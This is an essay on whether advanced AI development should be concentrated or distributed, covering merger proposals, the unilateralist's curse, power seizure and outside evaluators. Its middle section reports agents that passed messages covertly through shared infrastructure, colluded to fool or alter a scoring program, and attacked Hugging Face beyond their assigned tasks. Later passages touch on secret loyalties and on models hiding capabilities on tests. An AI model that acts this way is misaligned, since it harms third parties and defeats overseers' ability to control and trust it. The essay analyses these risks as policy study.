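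A high estimate of the danger supports merging AI projects only if merging would reduce that danger. Forethought doubts that merging would reduce it much, because it expects China to speed up. If merging also sped up American development, the dangerous stage would arrive sooner, leaving less time for safety research.

### A safer design for a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to merge but proposes seven safety features for a project run by the US government. Such a project would have one clear advantage over competing companies: it could limit dangerous capabilities without the risk that a less careful American rival would overtake it.

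Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run. The request would go to a designated senior colleague, who would be kept away from the model so that it could not manipulate them. Longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people, with the final decision made by a civilian board of technical experts with legal powers from Congress. Before each new stage, such as using a model for research inside the project, the technical team would have to convince a supermajority of the board that it was safe. Staff who disagreed with a decision could challenge it anonymously through a representative.

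Separate teams would audit the project and estimate the risk of catastrophe. Other teams would prepare for crises with foreign governments and develop ways to verify a treaty limiting AI. Finally, the project would limit how much of its own research AI could take over.

These measures would work much better against accidents than against abuse of power, which Hastings-Woodhouse mostly leaves outside the paper's scope. The proposed board is modeled on agencies whose members the president appoints. Senate confirmation and limits on how many members come from one party would help keep it independent, but even an independent board would judge only whether a system was technically safe. It could not object if the government used a system that worked as intended in a dangerous way.

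### The unilateralist's curse

There is another argument for a single project, and it applies even if nobody is racing. Suppose five groups could each take a step that would in fact be harmful, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights. All of them mean well and study the risk, but each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the step safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

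1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 41%.

A single group with the same judgement would go ahead only 10% of the time. When any group can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, a problem that the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse.

The 41% figure assumes that the groups make mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same flawed test, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the risk falls towards 10%. A single project also makes many decisions. If it considered five harmful steps, with a 10% chance of misjudging each, its chance of taking at least one would also be 41%.

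Groups can escape the curse without merging. Suppose the five agree to act only if at least three of them judge a step safe. A harmful step then goes ahead only if three or more make the same mistake, which has a probability of

10 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> × 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.1<sup>4</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.9%.

That is less than a tenth of the single group's risk, because the decision depends on five judgements instead of one. Forethought suggests a related arrangement, in which companies would need a central body's approval to train significantly more capable AI. The agreement would be hard to enforce, since a group that is sure it is right has a reason to break it, and developers in other countries might never join.

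A merged project would lose those independent judgements, and its mistakes might last longer. If four rivals each had an independent 30% chance of noticing a hidden fault in a model, the chance that at least one would notice it would be 1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 76%. Without rivals, the project would depend on its own staff and inspectors to find the fault and on its leaders to admit it.

### Seizing power with AI

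Those leaders might also use AI to seize power. Anyone seizing a country has always needed many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep the state running. Sufficiently capable AI could do much of that work, and AI can already replace the analysts who might refuse to read a population's private records.

Forethought thinks a single project would make it easier for a small group to keep the strongest AI system to itself, or to build a secret loyalty into a system that the whole government uses. With several projects, rivals would have systems of similar strength, and more outside experts would know how to look for secret loyalties. Competition offers less protection if one company uses its AI to speed up its research and pulls far ahead. Nobody has yet used AI to take over a country, so estimates of the risk rest on reasoning about how it might happen.

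### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

The safety case for a few closed developers depends on their ability to control their own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate, two of them from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

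OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent attacks a piece of software and retrieves a string, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but they all installed software through the same internal system. One agent began leaving messages there by creating folders that others could see. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way in about five days.

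Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they believed the scoring program would read their records and disqualify them for getting the flag the wrong way, so they began large joint projects to fool the program or alter the records. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, though they recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks. They apparently did so more to learn how the scoring worked than to steal answers. According to the investigators, the scoring program made no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

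Closed development failed here without any outsider misusing the models or obtaining their weights. The harm began during the developer's own testing. Merging OpenAI with its rivals would not have removed the cause, because a single project would also need to test its agents' hacking skills and could make the same mistake in isolating them. The attack also gives reason to doubt that a large number of AI systems would keep each other in check, since hundreds of these agents cooperated once they had an obstacle in common, even though they had many different tasks.

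Central control did help the investigation afterwards. OpenAI had records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and gave the investigators more than 1,000 complete transcripts. Nobody could have collected that evidence if the agents had been running on thousands of private computers.

OpenAI largely set the limits of the investigation. The investigators spent six days on its premises, and the company chose which dates they could cover. The investigation did not cover a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions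 during drafting.

A commenter on the online version of *Brief independent investigation* wants investigators to have access and editorial independence like those of the US agency that investigates air crashes, with a law to compel companies if necessary. METR has also called for deeper investigations that would trace misbehaviour to its causes in training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These could take weeks or months. Six days was enough to establish much of what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had fixed the cause.

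### Outside evaluators and company control

Evaluators used to test models mostly after they were finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. In September 2026, leading AI companies promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees.

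Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR, an independent evaluator, internal access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

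METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had the right to tell readers that evidence was missing, which is much better than silence, but readers still cannot check the conclusions. A merged project would have no American competitors to keep secrets from, though the government might well classify the same evidence.

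OpenAI's programme began a month later and is narrower. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to look for models that try to undermine their developers' control. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work. Transluce, another evaluator, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the access appears much more restricted than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it.

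Altman made his promise in response to Anthropic's, so competition did encourage safety here, as Forethought had suggested it could. But matching a competitor's promise is easier than delivering the same access. And the evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't affect decisions about development, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns.

Shareholders are unlikely to be much of a check on Anthropic. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the company's plan for going public gave them almost no control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects most of the board. On almost all other matters, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their holding company. They lose that control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has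 no end date, but the company's rules allow for amending it.

Anthropic's trust structure makes it harder for investors to push the company into neglecting safety for profit. It also leaves a very small group in charge of one of the world's strongest AI developers. The trust can choose directors who will challenge the founders, but neither the trustees nor the founders answer to the public.

### Who should hold the strongest systems?

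Some people would accept far more concentration than this. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* argues that if many people had artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human, they could use it to invent weapons and build still better AI, and whoever attacked first might win. Preventing such an attack could require monitoring everyone's computers and workshops, which would concentrate power anyway and destroy privacy.

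The author therefore thinks it may be safer for one person or a small group to control ASI. The author argues that rulers have mostly done harm because of greed, fear of rivals or bad information, and that a ruler with secure power and an honest ASI adviser would have none of these problems. The author puts the chance of a good outcome at 90% to 99%. A critic objects that this dismisses the record of past dictatorships by claiming that none of them was a real test of the idea.

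The point about stability is much stronger than the point about rulers. No one has ever held such secure power, so the claim that secure power improves people is a guess based on psychology, as the author largely admits. Even on the author's own figures, the chance of a terrible outcome is between 1% and 10%, and that outcome might be irreversible. The author would prefer a slowdown to either arrangement, and would distribute AI widely until it became an existential threat.

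Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, argues in *All Watched Over* (2026) that nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence, including a well-meaning AI. He accepts that the dangers are real, but writes that governments have often used such dangers to justify taking away freedoms, and that centralised means may never lead to a decentralised future. He does not explain how to keep the strongest systems distributed while they need ever larger data centres.

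Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, proposes a well-funded research commons in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Scientists there could work on advanced AI without joining a private company. He regards safety as a process of correcting errors, which needs many people able to find them. His example of the danger of concentrated power is an Anthropic policy that could quietly worsen a model's answers when someone seemed to be using it to train a competitor. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Konwinski concedes that the commons could not match the largest companies' budgets, so it would be better at checking their work than at competing with them.

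Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, also want public-interest institutions, which they think should offer a middle course between secrecy and unrestricted release. Trusted researchers could study a model's weights in a secure setting without publishing them. Asawa and Gonzalez object that companies currently decide which evaluators get access and what those evaluators may study. The restrictions on METR and Apollo Research support this objection, although both organizations gained more access after the two wrote their paper in June.

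The argument for openness predates these models. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) warned that licensing AI development would give a few companies full use of a technology that everyone else could reach only through a restricted service. He feared that society might be unable to undo this imbalance, and wanted governments to regulate how people use AI instead of how developers build it. His warning about power still holds, but he also argued that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The Hugging Face attack shows that this distinction between development and use offers little protection when developers have to run agents to test them.

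Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would distribute power by strengthening defence first. Buterin (2025), in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, calls his approach d/acc, for decentralised and democratic defensive acceleration. It aims to develop protective technology fast enough to keep up with attackers and make it available to everyone. He has also proposed forcing companies to share technology, according to CryptoNewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse*. Forced sharing suits software better than biology, where it could spread a weapon years before a defence was ready.

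### Concentrate first or spread first?

Several of these positions are compatible if they apply at different times. For example, developers could restrict access to a dangerous capability while defences are weak and widen it once defenders have caught up. Project Glasswing followed this order, although Z.ai, a competitor, ended the restriction by publishing a similar model. With no competitor to do this, a single project could keep its advantage for as long as it liked.

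The early history of nuclear weapons gives some reason to doubt that a single leading AI project would give up its lead. In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up once an international body had control of nuclear technology. The Soviet Union rejected the terms, and the American monopoly ended in 1949 when the Soviets tested their own bomb.

The opposite order is to spread AI early, before anyone's lead becomes decisive. People could then learn to use and defend against it, and a would-be dictator would face opponents with similar tools. But any dangerous ability in those early models would be permanently public. Early release also may not keep power balanced for long, because wide access to this year's models gives little protection against a much stronger one built by a single company next year.

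A third approach is to base the rule on capability instead of date. Developers could publish models that pose little danger, restrict those that fail specific tests, and reconsider each restriction as defences improve. Defences should improve much sooner for software than for biology.

Forethought suggests a similar rule to limit how far ahead one company can get. The leader would have to sell other AI projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If we assume it grows 15-fold a year, those models would be about ten months old (ln(10)/ln(15) years). Open-weight developers have recently been less than that far behind closed ones in hacking ability, so the rule would matter most if they fell further behind or stopped publishing.

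Rules based on capability need tests that models cannot cheat. The agents at OpenAI spent days trying to deceive a scoring program, so a model might get a reassuring result only because it hid what it can do. Someone also has to set the thresholds, and Howard warned that a board with the power to license AI development could become the most powerful group in the world. Setting the thresholds in public law and letting courts review the board's decisions would reduce that danger.

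### What people could undo

The orders also differ in how easily people could correct a mistake.

| Decision | What it would take to reverse it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a model's weights | Everyone with a copy deletes it | Nobody can find every copy |
| Withhold one model's weights | The developer publishes them | The developer may profit from keeping them |
| Merge all the leading projects | The government divides the staff, chips and weights among new ones | Leaders may refuse, and their AI could help them resist |

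Releasing a model's weights is more certain to be permanent than letting a group entrench its power, which could possibly be reversed. Splitting up a project would be technically simple, because anyone with access to the weights can copy them. However, the danger from a published hacking model may shrink as people fix their software, while a group with entrenched power can use that power to gain more. A published model that helped people design pandemic viruses could stay dangerous for much longer than a hacking model.

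Suppose publishing a model now would lead to disaster with probability *m*, and publishing it after a delay would do so with probability *n*. The delay itself allows someone to entrench their power with probability *e*. If the outcomes are equally bad and all three probabilities are small, waiting is better when

*e* < *m* − *n*.

Withholding one model for six months while several companies compete adds very little to *e*, so even a modest safety benefit can justify the delay. Merging every leading project indefinitely could add a lot. Someone can therefore support restricting a dangerous model and still oppose a single project.

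Evidence could change whether it is better to concentrate AI first or spread it first. Concentrating first would look better if tests showed that open models gave substantial help with biological attacks, or if the cost of break-ins rose after each open release. It would also look better if defenders repaired most of the serious flaws during the delay and companies lifted restrictions when they had promised to. The case for spreading first would be stronger if open releases caused little measurable harm and companies suppressed evaluators' findings or kept restrictions long after the public had equivalent models. It would be stronger still if a government used AI that only it had against courts or elections, but that evidence might come too late to act on.

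For rules based on capability, the most useful evidence would be a record of whether capability tests predict harm. Evaluators could publish forecasts when a model is released, then compare them with what people and agents do with it over the following year.
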